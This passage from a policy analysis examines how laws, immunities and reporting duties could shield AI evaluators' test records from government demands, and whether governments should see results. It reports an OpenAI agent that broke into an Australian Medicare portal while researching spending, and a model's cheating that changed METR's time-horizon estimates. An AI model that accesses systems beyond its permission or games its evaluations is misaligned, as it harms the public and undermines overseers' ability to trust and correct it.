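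The exemption from public-records requests matters more now that the government reviews frontier models before release. In September 2026 the non-profit Protect Democracy asked a federal court to speed up its requests for records on that review and on Gold Eagle, a federal clearinghouse that works with AI companies to find and fix software flaws. According to its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), the group is asking for the legal basis of both programmes, their terms and the names of participating companies. It is not asking for test results, but another requester could. Unless the 2015 Act or a similar statute applied, the agency would have to rely on the general exemption for trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and a requester could dispute in court whether each record qualified.

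### The 2015 Act's lapses and extensions

Congress wrote the Act to expire after ten years and has since renewed it for only months at a time. DWT's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) gives the dates up to last February. DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026) reported that the latest extension was in a stopgap funding law. President Trump signed that law on 2 September, according to Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*.

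| Period | Status of the 2015 Act |
|---|---|
| 18 December 2015 to 30 September 2025 | In force |
| 30 September to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed for about six weeks |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force under a temporary renewal |
| 30 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed for several days |
| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | In force under a spending law |
| 30 September to 11 December 2026 | In force under the stopgap law |

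The Act therefore did not lapse on 30 September 2026, but it will expire on 11 December unless Congress acts again. The House version of the annual defence bill would extend it through 2035 and add a definition of AI (MeriTalk, *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*). The Senate version has no extension. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the homeland security committee, considers the federal cybersecurity agency's past work a threat to free speech and will support a long renewal only if it comes with new restrictions on the agency (Starks 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*).

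On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took the first procedural step towards a large funding package that might include the defence bill. Negotiators had not yet released the text (Richman, 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*), so it was still unclear a week before the deadline whether the Act would survive.

The law firm DWT advises companies to check whether they have another legal basis for sharing threat information. An evaluator would also struggle to rely on a protection that Congress renewed a few months at a time, because its agreements with developers can last longer than that. Failure to renew the Act could also disrupt the Gold Eagle programme, which a senior official said would be "fundamentally challenged" without it, according to Protect Democracy.

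### Aviation safety reports through NASA

US aviation uses a limit of this kind to encourage people to report their own mistakes. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares the reports. A federal regulation bars the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from using the reports "in any enforcement action", except for information about accidents and crimes, which the programme excludes.

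The FAA can still investigate the same event using other evidence. If it finds a violation, it generally waives the penalty for a person who reported the event to NASA within ten days, as long as the violation was inadvertent and the person meets some other conditions. People who report therefore get a direct benefit as well as confidentiality.

An AI version could send evaluators' findings to a technical institute instead of the FTC. However, removing names would protect confidentiality less well than it does in aviation, which has many thousands of pilots. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a description of an incident or a training method could easily identify the company.

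### A duty of secrecy on the receiving authority

In the European Union, the Commission can demand a developer's documents but must keep them confidential. *Article 78* of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else "involved in the application of this Regulation" to "respect the confidentiality of information and data obtained in carrying out their tasks", and in particular to protect trade secrets and source code. It also requires authorities to ask only for data they strictly need, to secure it, and to delete it when they no longer need it.

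The duty covers experts whom the Commission appoints, but the article does not settle whether it also covers an evaluator that a developer hires on its own initiative. Such an evaluator could argue that it is covered because it is helping the developer comply with the Act.

The duty has several exceptions. Authorities can exchange information with each other, issue public warnings, and share confidential information with regulators outside the EU under suitable agreements. The article also leaves in place duties to provide information under national criminal law. Trade secret protection does not cover disclosures that EU trade secrets law permits, such as some by whistleblowers. The European Commission's *Recital 167* page lists business secrets, effective enforcement of the Act, national security and the integrity of criminal proceedings among the interests that authorities must protect.

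EU law also gives the public a right to request the Commission's documents. The Commission can refuse in order to protect commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. Article 78 therefore protects a developer's information well from rivals and moderately well from the public, but not from the Commission itself.

### Immunity for an international body

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear facilities, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants. Both need information that companies and governments consider secret. Their member states protect this information by requiring staff to keep it secret and granting each organisation's files legal immunity.

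The IAEA's founding statute forbids its staff to disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information they learn at work. The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement with a state requires the agency to take "every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets". Inspectors may pass specific information to the IAEA's governing board and to staff who need it, but generally not to anyone else. A separate agreement on privileges and immunities makes the IAEA's archives and documents inviolable, so authorities in countries that have accepted it may not search or seize them.

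A state can also ask the IAEA to examine especially sensitive design information on the state's own premises. The IAEA then takes no copy, but the state must keep the information available for later checks. Embedded AI evaluators work in much the same way.

The Chemical Weapons Convention contains a detailed annex on confidentiality. OPCW staff sign individual secrecy agreements that bind them for five years after they leave. During an inspection, their papers have the same inviolability as a diplomat's. A facility can cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers during some inspections if it makes a reasonable effort to show compliance another way. If a staff member seriously breaches confidentiality, the Director-General can waive their immunity so a court can hear the case.

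Immunity depends on governments continuing to accept it. In the United States, the president decides which organisations benefit from the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945 and can withdraw or limit their immunity by executive order. Immunity also does not keep all information from member states. The IAEA reports its findings to a board of their representatives, and the OPCW gives its members data they need to judge each other's compliance.

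No comparable body tests frontier AI models. National AI safety institutes work together, but each belongs to its own government. A private evaluator cannot obtain this immunity by contract or by moving abroad. States would have to create a new organisation or give the task to an existing one.

### Laws that block foreign demands

A country can also try to protect records from other governments with a blocking statute, which forbids people to hand the records over. Such a statute does not limit what the country's own authorities can demand.

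Under Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, an order from a court or authority outside the EU to transfer or disclose personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it is "based on an international agreement", such as a treaty on legal assistance. Article 48 leaves open the GDPR's other grounds for transferring data, so a firm may sometimes be able to comply lawfully without a treaty. The article also covers only personal data, so it would apply to the names of volunteers in an uplift study but not to a model's architecture.

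The EU's Data Act is more relevant to technical records. Article 32 requires cloud providers to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the EU when disclosure would conflict with EU or national law. Without an international agreement, the provider may comply only when the foreign legal system meets certain conditions, including review by a court. The provider must generally tell the customer about the request before complying, but can delay this for law enforcement reasons. In the earlier example of the transcript stored in Dublin, this rule would apply to the cloud company but not to the California evaluator.

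The ban in China's Data Security Law, described earlier, is broader and can apply to a test transcript that contains no personal data.

Suppose a US evaluator runs a test from an office in Shanghai and keeps the only transcript there. If a US grand jury subpoenas the transcript, the evaluator risks contempt in the United States for refusing and a fine in China for complying without official approval. It can ask the Chinese authorities for permission, but it may not get an answer before the US deadline. It can also ask the US court to narrow the subpoena or have prosecutors request the transcript through the legal assistance treaty between the two countries. US courts weigh the interests of both countries in such cases, and they do not automatically excuse a refusal because foreign law bans disclosure.

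A blocking statute therefore works best for a firm that has no staff or assets in the country making the demand. A firm with a presence in both countries may have to choose which law to break. An evaluator can usually avoid this conflict by not storing sensitive records in a country with a broad blocking statute, but it then loses any protection the statute offered.

### Safe harbours and proposals for AI evaluators

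Proposals to protect AI researchers often use the term "safe harbour", but they address retaliation by developers rather than government demands for data. A developer's terms of service may forbid the kind of testing that finds safety problems, and a researcher who ignores them risks a suspended account or a lawsuit. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to sue or ban people who do such research in good faith. Brundage and colleagues want policymakers as well as developers to create targeted safe harbours for research and auditing. They say the protection should cover only auditors who follow established best practices, and should not leave a "liability gap", in which nobody is responsible for harm.

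A researcher protected by a safe harbour would still have to obey a subpoena. Some safe harbours also restrain prosecutors. The US Justice Department, for example, has a policy of not charging good-faith security researchers under the main US computer crime law. But a promise not to prosecute someone for testing a model does not prevent the government from demanding the results.

No one appears to have proposed a law that would protect AI evaluators' records from government demands. The nearest measures cover other information. The AI provisions in the House defence bill would update the rules on sharing cyber threat information. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, exempts critical safety incident reports submitted by frontier developers from the state's public-records law. Neither would help an evaluator that received an FTC demand.

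The lack of a proposal may be partly due to how new the problem is, since the FTC's AI inquiry began only in the summer of 2026. Without a proposal, nobody has yet worked out who would count as an evaluator, which records the law would cover, or who would decide disputes.

### One transcript under each protection

The table shows what each protection would achieve in the earlier example, where an evaluator in California stores a transcript with a US cloud company in Dublin. Suppose that the transcript shows the model finding a previously unknown flaw in hospital software. The table applies the 2015 Act and Article 78 as they stand, and the other two protections as if lawmakers had extended them to AI evaluations.

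| Protection | What it would stop | What it would not stop |
|---|---|---|
| A bar like that in health research certificates | US subpoenas and FTC demands to the evaluator, and US demands to the cloud company for its copy | Irish or other foreign orders; demands for the developer's own records |
| The 2015 Act | Public-records requests for a copy the evaluator shared with the government; regulatory action based on that copy | A subpoena for the evaluator's original; use of the shared copy against listed crimes |
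| AI Act, Article 78 | Disclosure by the Commission to rivals, if it had obtained a copy from the developer | Use by the Commission to enforce the Act; exchange with other authorities; any US demand |
| Immunity like the IAEA's | Orders in member countries for a copy in the international body's archives | Demands for copies that the evaluator or developer also kept; reports to member states |

A US bar would remove the transcript from C_E and C_H, the information that the US government can compel from the evaluator and its host. Immunity would do the same if the international body ran the test itself and held the only copy. Neither the 2015 Act nor Article 78 reduces K_G, the information that the government can learn.

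The protection a developer needs therefore depends on what it fears. If it mainly worries that a rival will read the transcript, a duty of secrecy may be enough. If it worries that a regulator will use a candid test against it, it needs a limit on use that also covers records obtained by subpoena. If it fears that an intelligence agency will learn how to attack hospital software, it can rely only on a bar or immunity, because the agency needs to read the transcript only once to learn the attack.

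Limits on use are also hard to enforce. An investigator who has read a transcript knows what to look for elsewhere, and the developer may be unable to show where a later question came from. A strict law would make the government prove that it got its evidence independently, but the 2015 Act contains no such rule.

### Repeal and the concealment of wrongdoing

A legislature can repeal a protection it has granted, so an evaluator might collect sensitive records under one law and receive a demand for them after a new majority has repealed it. The 2015 Act shows that a protection can also lapse without a repeal vote if Congress fails to agree on an extension.

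Lawmakers can reduce this risk by making protection for existing records outlast the law. Under the text on GovInfo, the 2015 Act's provisions continue to apply to information obtained before it expires, so a lapse affects only later sharing. Information collected under a health research certificate also keeps its protection "for perpetuity", and under the regulations on GovInfo, the end of a certificate does not affect people who took part while it was in force.

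The continuing protection guards better against expiry than against deliberate repeal, because a later Congress could repeal it too, and US courts often apply new procedural rules to old facts. But passing a law takes time and happens in public, whereas a prosecutor can issue a subpoena in an afternoon. An evaluator would probably have some warning of a repeal and could delete records it no longer needed, unless it already had a duty to preserve them.

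The more serious objection is that a privilege can hide wrongdoing. Suppose an evaluator's transcripts show that a developer released a model knowing it would help people attack hospitals. If the law barred every demand for the transcripts, neither prosecutors nor victims could use the best evidence. A developer might even give damaging documents to an evaluator to try to keep them secret.

Oxford Law Blogs (2025) makes a related criticism of Article 78, that companies can obstruct oversight by invoking trade secrecy with little evidence. This criticism is more convincing as it applies to outsiders who want information from the authorities than to the authorities themselves, because Article 78 does not entitle a developer to refuse a request under Article 91.

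Existing privileges limit concealment in two ways. First, they usually exclude serious misconduct. The NASA programme excludes crimes, and the patient safety law lets a judge examine protected material in private and allow its use in a criminal case if it contains evidence of a crime, is relevant to the case and is not reasonably available elsewhere. Second, the patient safety law protects the analysis but not the underlying facts, so a hospital cannot make a patient's medical record privileged by sending it to a patient safety organisation.

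The distinction between analysis and facts works less well for AI. A hospital keeps the medical record whatever happens to the analysis, but an evaluator's transcript may be the only record of what a model did in a test. Investigators could repeat the test, but the model may answer differently the second time, and the developer may have changed or withdrawn it. A law for AI evaluators could strongly protect working notes and drafts but let a judge order the release of a transcript that investigators could not replace. Developers would then be less certain that transcripts would stay confidential, and these are often the records they most want to protect.

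## The case for government access to evaluation results

A developer and an evaluator can agree to keep a finding secret, but if the model is dangerous, other people bear most of the harm. The case for government access rests on those people's interests. A strict NDA, a deletion date or a sealed enclave can hide evidence of a dangerous release as effectively as a legal privilege can.

An evaluation transcript may show a model finding an unknown flaw in hospital software. Hospitals cannot fix the flaw until they learn of it. The developer may warn them, but it may also want to finish its own investigation first, or its lawyers may advise it to admit nothing. A government agency with the transcript could warn every hospital at once and check whether known attackers are already using the flaw.

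Developers also decide much of what the public learns, because agreements like METR's with OpenAI can let them stop an evaluator from publishing its conclusions. An evaluator that objects to such terms risks losing its access. If a regulator also received the findings, at least one organisation that does not depend on the developer's goodwill would know them.

A regulator also needs some of the evidence behind a finding, or it cannot check the evaluator's work. METR published two very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol because the result depended on how METR counted cheating. A less careful evaluator might report only the lower one, and a regulator that saw only that figure would not know the evaluator had made a choice.

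This argument is much stronger for some records than for others. To judge whether a model can attack a hospital, a regulator needs the transcript of the attack and the test conditions. It rarely needs the model's architecture or release date. Access to records of internal incidents is harder to decide, because METR puts them in its most sensitive tier and a regulator has good reason to want them.

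### The intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The Australian Computer Society's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November.

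OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal model without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent first tried to get non-public data from another health agency and failed. It then found that anyone could send instructions through the Medicare portal's public reporting page without a password, and the portal would carry them out. It read parts of program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

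| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal (18 June in the United States) |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the intrusion internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public Services Australia inbox |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw, tells the Australian Signals Directorate and takes the portal offline |
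| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the intrusion |

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's complaint that the delay was "way too long". OpenAI apparently did not know about the intrusion for up to 55 of those days, and found it only when reviewing old training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face attack. It then waited at least 29 more days to email the agency, during which anyone else who discovered the flaw could have used it. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI wanted to finish its investigation before giving agencies a detailed account, and now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

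The case is good evidence for a duty to report incidents, but weaker evidence for government access to outside evaluators' files, because OpenAI found the intrusion in its own records. A power to demand documents would not have helped, since the Australian government did not know there was anything to ask for.

The government was also slow once it had the email. Services Australia took five days to confirm the flaw and initially rated its impact as low. On 18 September its security chief told the minister's office that he would ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would publish anything about the breach without the other's consent. Reporting a danger to a government therefore does not guarantee that the public will hear of it quickly.

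### Voluntary testing in the United States

The US government sees some test results because developers let it run the tests. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with it in August 2024. On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, under which government scientists would check new models for security flaws before release. The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation is responsible for the tests.

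Within a week, the announcement had disappeared from the department's website. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the link first led to an error message and later to the centre's own site. Neither the department nor the White House immediately explained the removal. It left the public with less information about the agreements, though it does not show that they had ended.

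President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, added another route. Section 3 gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking models' cyber capabilities and to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's classified systems, consults other officials and then decides which models are above the threshold. Agencies share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer might learn that its model is covered without learning exactly why.

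The same section directed agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model in development would be covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and help choose those partners.

The government's access is subject to "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection, use, and nondisclosure requirements". The order does not define these requirements. It also does not say whether the government tests the model through an API or receives the weights, or what the government must delete after 30 days. The framework was supposed to define the requirements, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The administration finished the framework by the deadline but did not publish it.

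### What a developer can infer about later use

A developer that takes part has presumably seen the terms, but an outside evaluator whose report the developer might pass on has only the text of the order, which offers little assurance about what happens once the report is shared.

The word "use" in the list of requirements suggests that the framework limits what agencies may do with the material. But section 5 of the order creates no enforceable rights against the government and does not impair any agency's legal authority, so the FTC can still demand the same records from the developer. A signed agreement might give the developer rights under contract law. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without legal authority, but it does not stop an agency from using them in an investigation. A statutory limit on use, like those in the 2015 cybersecurity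 law, would be firmer.

Section 4 may worry developers more. It directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, including by "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data". A developer that volunteered a report on an incident like the Medicare intrusion would be giving it to a government that prioritises such cases. Prosecutors would normally have to prove that the developer intended the unauthorised access, which would be hard if the agent had ignored the developer's instructions. The developer's lawyers might still advise it to keep the report short.

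The NSA's role raises a different concern, because the agency breaks into foreign networks and could use both a model that finds software flaws and the flaws themselves. The order's stated purpose for early access is secure innovation and stronger protection for critical infrastructure, but it does not explicitly ban offensive use.

Soon after the order, the government also showed how quickly it could act against a developer. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), on 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a directive that led the company to suspend worldwide access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 within 90 minutes. The department relied on an export-control power it had never used to restrict access to an AI model, and it lifted the controls on 30 June. The complaint does not claim that the directive drew on anything Anthropic had volunteered, but a developer could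 still reasonably consider the directive when deciding how much to show the government.

### The complaint that these reviews are too secret

Other critics think the government already keeps too much from the public. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House planned to give details of the framework only to companies in the process. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on the framework, reported that it covers models that are closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but that "state-of-the-art" has no clear definition. Smaller and open-source developers told Fortune (2026) they feared such rules would favour closed models with government approval.

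In *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, Juan Londoño (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that a secret review defeats its own purpose. He says people want evaluations so that someone other than the developer can confirm or reject the developer's safety claims. If outsiders don't know the criteria or the evaluators, an approval could reflect political favour or a missed flaw, and a refusal would be equally suspect. He accepts that the government should hide details that could help attackers, but sees no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one.

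Protect Democracy, the non-profit seeking records on the framework and on Gold Eagle, sued four agencies on 1 September 2026. It argues in its complaint that OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published detailed accounts of the Hugging Face attack within about six weeks, but nobody outside the government's review process can tell whether it tests for the same failure. Outside evaluators may therefore duplicate government tests or recommend safeguards that conflict with undisclosed requirements.

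The White House has argued that parts of the process legitimately need to stay secret and that some tests may involve classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. Protect Democracy replies that it wants no classified material. It asked for the framework's text, the terms of participation, the participants' names and the criteria for access, and in September it narrowed the request further.

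On 30 October the government refused to release anything. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the letter and the accompanying index, which list 30 records totalling 60 pages:

- a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July;
- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, which the government identifies as the record on its legal authority;
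- 28 emails and letters, totalling 46 pages, that tell developers which trusted partners may have early access to a model.

The refusal came despite an agreement the two sides reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal.

The government is withholding the framework mainly under the national security exemption, which covers only properly classified information. But a White House official had described the framework as unclassified in August. Officials can sometimes classify a document after someone has requested it, so the court may have to decide when and how they classified this one.

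The letter gives developers some reassurance. The government refused to name the trusted partners partly because it had worked out the list from confidential customer lists it had received for national security purposes. It also relied on the 2015 cybersecurity law, one of the protections developers would want it to invoke. But this shows only that the government will resist disclosure to the public, not what agencies do with the material themselves.

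The two complaints are compatible. A government could publish its rules, criteria and list of participants while keeping test results confidential, which would meet most of Protect Democracy's request. But Londoño also objects that the government does not publish its evaluation results, and he would withhold only details that could help attackers.

### Narrower forms of access

A government can act on a danger without seeing an evaluator's whole file. Under one compromise, it receives the evaluator's conclusions but no transcripts or internal documents. An agency might learn, for example, that a model can carry out a certain class of cyberattack with its safeguards off. This protects architecture and training methods well, and anyone who demanded the agency's copy would get little. But the agency has to trust the evaluator, and the two estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol show why that is a weakness.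 The agency could reduce this problem by asking for the evidence behind a few randomly chosen findings.

Another option is to require reports only about specified dangers. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the law generally counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the Medicare intrusion would probably not have qualified.

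A wider trigger would have covered the intrusion, such as a law requiring developers to report any unauthorised access by their models to someone else's computer within 72 hours of discovering it. If OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 12 August, it would have had to tell Australia by 15 August, 26 days before it did. The report could have been short, because Services Australia needed to know which page had the flaw and how the agent had used it, not the model's training history.

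Such a law also has to specify who reports. If an evaluator must report its findings directly, a developer may see the evaluator as an arm of the government and share less with it. Lawmakers could instead require the developer to report, and the evaluator to do so only if the developer misses the deadline. The evaluator's contract would have to allow that report, but the usual exception for legally required disclosures would probably cover it.

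A regulator could also inspect records on the developer's premises without taking copies, as IAEA inspectors can do with sensitive nuclear designs. This lets it check the evidence behind the conclusions while keeping the documents out of its own files, where other agencies or members of the public might seek them. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the US Supreme Court held that data an agency had a right to obtain, but had not obtained, were not agency records under the federal public-records law. Inspectors' own notes generally would be agency records. The method works only if the developer must preserve the originals and the regulator employs people who can understand them on the spot.

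Who receives an audit report largely determines what a government sees. A state that requires audits of AI developers, as Illinois does, can have the report sent to the developer, a state official or the public. If only the developer receives it, an agency has to know enough to ask for it. If a state official receives it, the state holds a copy and needs an exemption from its public-records law to keep it confidential. Publishing a summary and making the full report available for inspection would avoid creating another complete copy.

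The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 keeps much of the checking inside the companies. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the six signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027. Unless the companies also agree to send the auditor's findings to the government, an agency that wanted them would have to request or demand them.

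### A published duty compared with an unexpected demand

A developer can plan for a reporting duty because it knows in advance what it will have to disclose. Suppose it shares 100 documents with an evaluator, and five of them describe dangers that a published rule requires it to report. The government will see those five, and the developer can share the other 95 with less worry. If there were instead no such rule but a 5% chance that an agency would demand all 100, the government would still get five documents on average. But the developer would have a reason to hold back any of the 100, because it could not predict which ones would hurt it.

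The comparison assumes that the duty to report replaces the demand for documents, but an agency such as the FTC would keep its powers, and a report might prompt it to ask for the other 95 documents. A duty also gives developers a reason not to run tests that might produce a reportable result. Lawmakers could counter this by requiring the tests, or by tying the duty to events such as break-ins, which can happen whether or not anyone tests for them.

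Anthropic and OpenAI both kept working with outside evaluators after the FTC's unexpected demands in October 2026, which suggests that such demands do not end cooperation. But both companies had publicly promised to host evaluators, so backing out would have been embarrassing. Having evaluators work on site also limits what a government could obtain from them.

Aviation offers some evidence for predictable rules. Pilots and controllers have sent safety reports to NASA for 50 years, knowing in advance what the regulator may do with them. But that programme is voluntary and rewards people who report. A reporting requirement for AI developers would probably do the least harm to trust if it specified which dangers they must report, by when and to whom, and if it barred the government from using a prompt report to penalise a developer unless the misconduct was deliberate.

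## How much an outside evaluator adds to the risk of disclosure

Two views of how much an evaluator adds to a developer's exposure can both be right, because they concern different governments. The first is that an evaluator adds almost nothing, since the developer's own government can often demand the same records directly from the developer. The second is that an evaluator or host in another country gives a second government a new way to obtain the developer's secrets.

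### A worked example with invented probabilities

Suppose a developer describes a secret training method to an evaluator, which keeps notes. For any one government, let p_M be the chance that it obtains the secret from the developer over five years. Let p_E be the chance that it obtains it from the evaluator or its host, and p_both the chance that it would succeed by both routes. Without the evaluator, the government's chance is p_M. With the evaluator, it is

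p_M + p_E − p_both,

so the evaluator adds p_E − p_both. All the probabilities below are invented, because nobody has published data from which to estimate real ones.

In the first example, the developer, evaluator and host are in the same country, p_M is 10% and p_E is 4%. If the two routes were independent, p_both would be 10% × 4% = 0.4%, and adding the evaluator would raise the government's chance of getting the data from 10% to 13.6%.

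In practice the two routes are closely linked. The same incident tends to prompt both demands, and an investigator who can get an order for the evaluator's notes can usually get one for the developer's originals. Suppose that in 90% of the cases where the government obtains the secret from the evaluator, it would have obtained it from the developer anyway. Then p_both is 3.6%, and using an evaluator raises the government's chance of obtaining the secret only from 10% to 10.4%.

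If the evaluator and its host were instead in a country where the developer has no staff, assets or customers, that country's government might have a 0.5% chance of obtaining the secret from the developer and a 4% chance of obtaining it from the evaluator. Since p_both cannot exceed the smaller of the two, overlap can take at most half a percentage point off their sum. The evaluator therefore raises this government's chance of obtaining the secret from 0.5% to at least 4%, however closely the demands are linked, because the government had little chance of getting it from the developer anyway.

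The move also makes it harder for the developer's own government to reach the evaluator. The table uses a lower assumed p_E of 1% for that government.

| Where the evaluator is | Which government | Without the evaluator | With it, independent demands | With it, closely linked demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same country as the developer | The shared government | 10% | 13.6% | 10.4% |
| Abroad | The developer's | 10% | 10.9% | 10.1% |
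| Abroad | The evaluator's | 0.5% | 4.5% | 4.0% |

An evaluator adds less risk if its government can also compel the developer to disclose data, even if the developer is based abroad. If the developer did enough business in the evaluator's country for p_M to be 5% there, the evaluator would add no risk under full overlap. The European Commission, for example, can demand documents from any developer that sells a general-purpose model in the EU. A local sales office might be less useful to a police investigation, because it may be unable to obtain training records from headquarters.

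### Test questions and rivals' files

The same-country argument applies only to secrets the developer already has, not to the evaluator's private test questions. If the developer has never seen them, p_M is zero and the full 4% risk remains. If the developer logs the questions when the test is run, its government can demand them from the developer too. On the closely linked figures above, this raises the government's chance of getting them from 4% to 10.4%.

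The argument is also weaker when an evaluator keeps several rivals' secrets in one place, as METR did after its pilot with four developers. Suppose a government has a 10% chance of obtaining each developer's secret directly. If these chances were independent, it would have a 0.01% chance of obtaining all four. If it could also get all four from an evaluator with one order, that chance might rise to about 4%. An industry-wide inquiry would make the chances less independent. If it gave the government a 3% chance of obtaining all four secrets directly, the evaluator might add as little as one percentage point.

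A broad order could also expose the records of a company that nobody was investigating. An agency looking into one developer might ask an evaluator for everything it has on AI agents that evade monitoring, and receive three competitors' incident records as well. The evaluator can reduce this risk by keeping a separate file for each client and objecting to demands for files on the other companies. What its staff remember is harder to separate. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who review several companies could inadvertently carry knowledge from one to another. These staff could also have to testify.

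### Who has received demands so far

As of early December 2026, no public report appears to identify an AI evaluator that has received a government order for its records. News coverage of METR and of Irregular, a company that tests models' cyber capabilities, describes only orders to developers. The FTC's inquiry covers METR, but it is not publicly known whether METR has received one of the demands the agency is expected to send to third-party organisations.

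This is weak evidence that evaluators are safe. There are few evaluators, the inquiry is only months old, organizations that receive a demand do not always announce it, and an evaluator might not know about a secret order to its host.

The known demands after the Hugging Face attack fit the view that governments go to the developer first. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI for its safety protocols and records of model behaviour, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack*. At the end of September, California's attorney general issued a subpoena on cybersecurity incidents and risks, which the California Department of Justice announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The FTC sent demands to OpenAI and Anthropic two weeks later.

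Senator Josh Hawley had read the evaluators' work, but he asked OpenAI for the documents. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) reports that his letter to the company of 9 September cited the assessment by METR and Redwood Research. The letter was a request, not a subpoena, and CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reports that it contained 16 detailed questions.

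The same letter suggests why an investigator might later turn to an evaluator. Hawley complained that OpenAI had redacted important details about the main model in the attack, which an evaluator may remember or have in its notes. A small non-profit with few lawyers might also answer sooner than OpenAI. House members had asked OpenAI for internal incident logs by 24 August, and it supplied only some of them, a week late, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026).

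Representative Greg Casar, one of OpenAI's critics in the House, complained that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was no substitute for public release. His party, the Democrats, will gain the power to issue subpoenas when it takes control of both chambers on 3 January 2027, and could use it to pursue the matter. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks what members say they will investigate. Recent entries concern Google, Nvidia and technology contractors to the Department of Homeland Security.

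### The argument that the evaluator's country decides

Some people would judge an evaluator first by which government has jurisdiction over it, and only then by its contract or security. Cory argues this way about Chinese firms' data in general. He says American firms abroad remain subject to warrants, subpoenas and court orders, but independent judges can review these, and the large US cloud companies publish figures on the demands they receive. He argues that Chinese firms have no comparable protection at home and that "no amount of corporate compliance investment" can solve the problem. A developer that accepts this argument should keep its secrets away from any evaluator or host under Chinese jurisdiction, even if the staff are honest.

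Cory concedes that public evidence cannot settle whether China deliberately uses its companies' expansion abroad to collect foreign data. He thinks this matters little because the firms have a standing duty to cooperate. The lack of evidence matters more for estimating risk, because a standing legal power puts no upper limit on p_E but does not show how often intelligence agencies would want an evaluator's files.

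The argument is strongest for a US developer with no business in China. The Chinese government has almost no legal route to that developer's secrets, so a Chinese evaluator would add nearly all of its own p_E. A domestic evaluator adds much less for a Chinese developer, because the state could already demand the developer's records directly. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that China's counterpart to the Western AI safety institutes did not appear to test frontier models itself in mid-2025. Several of its member organisations did, including the government-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

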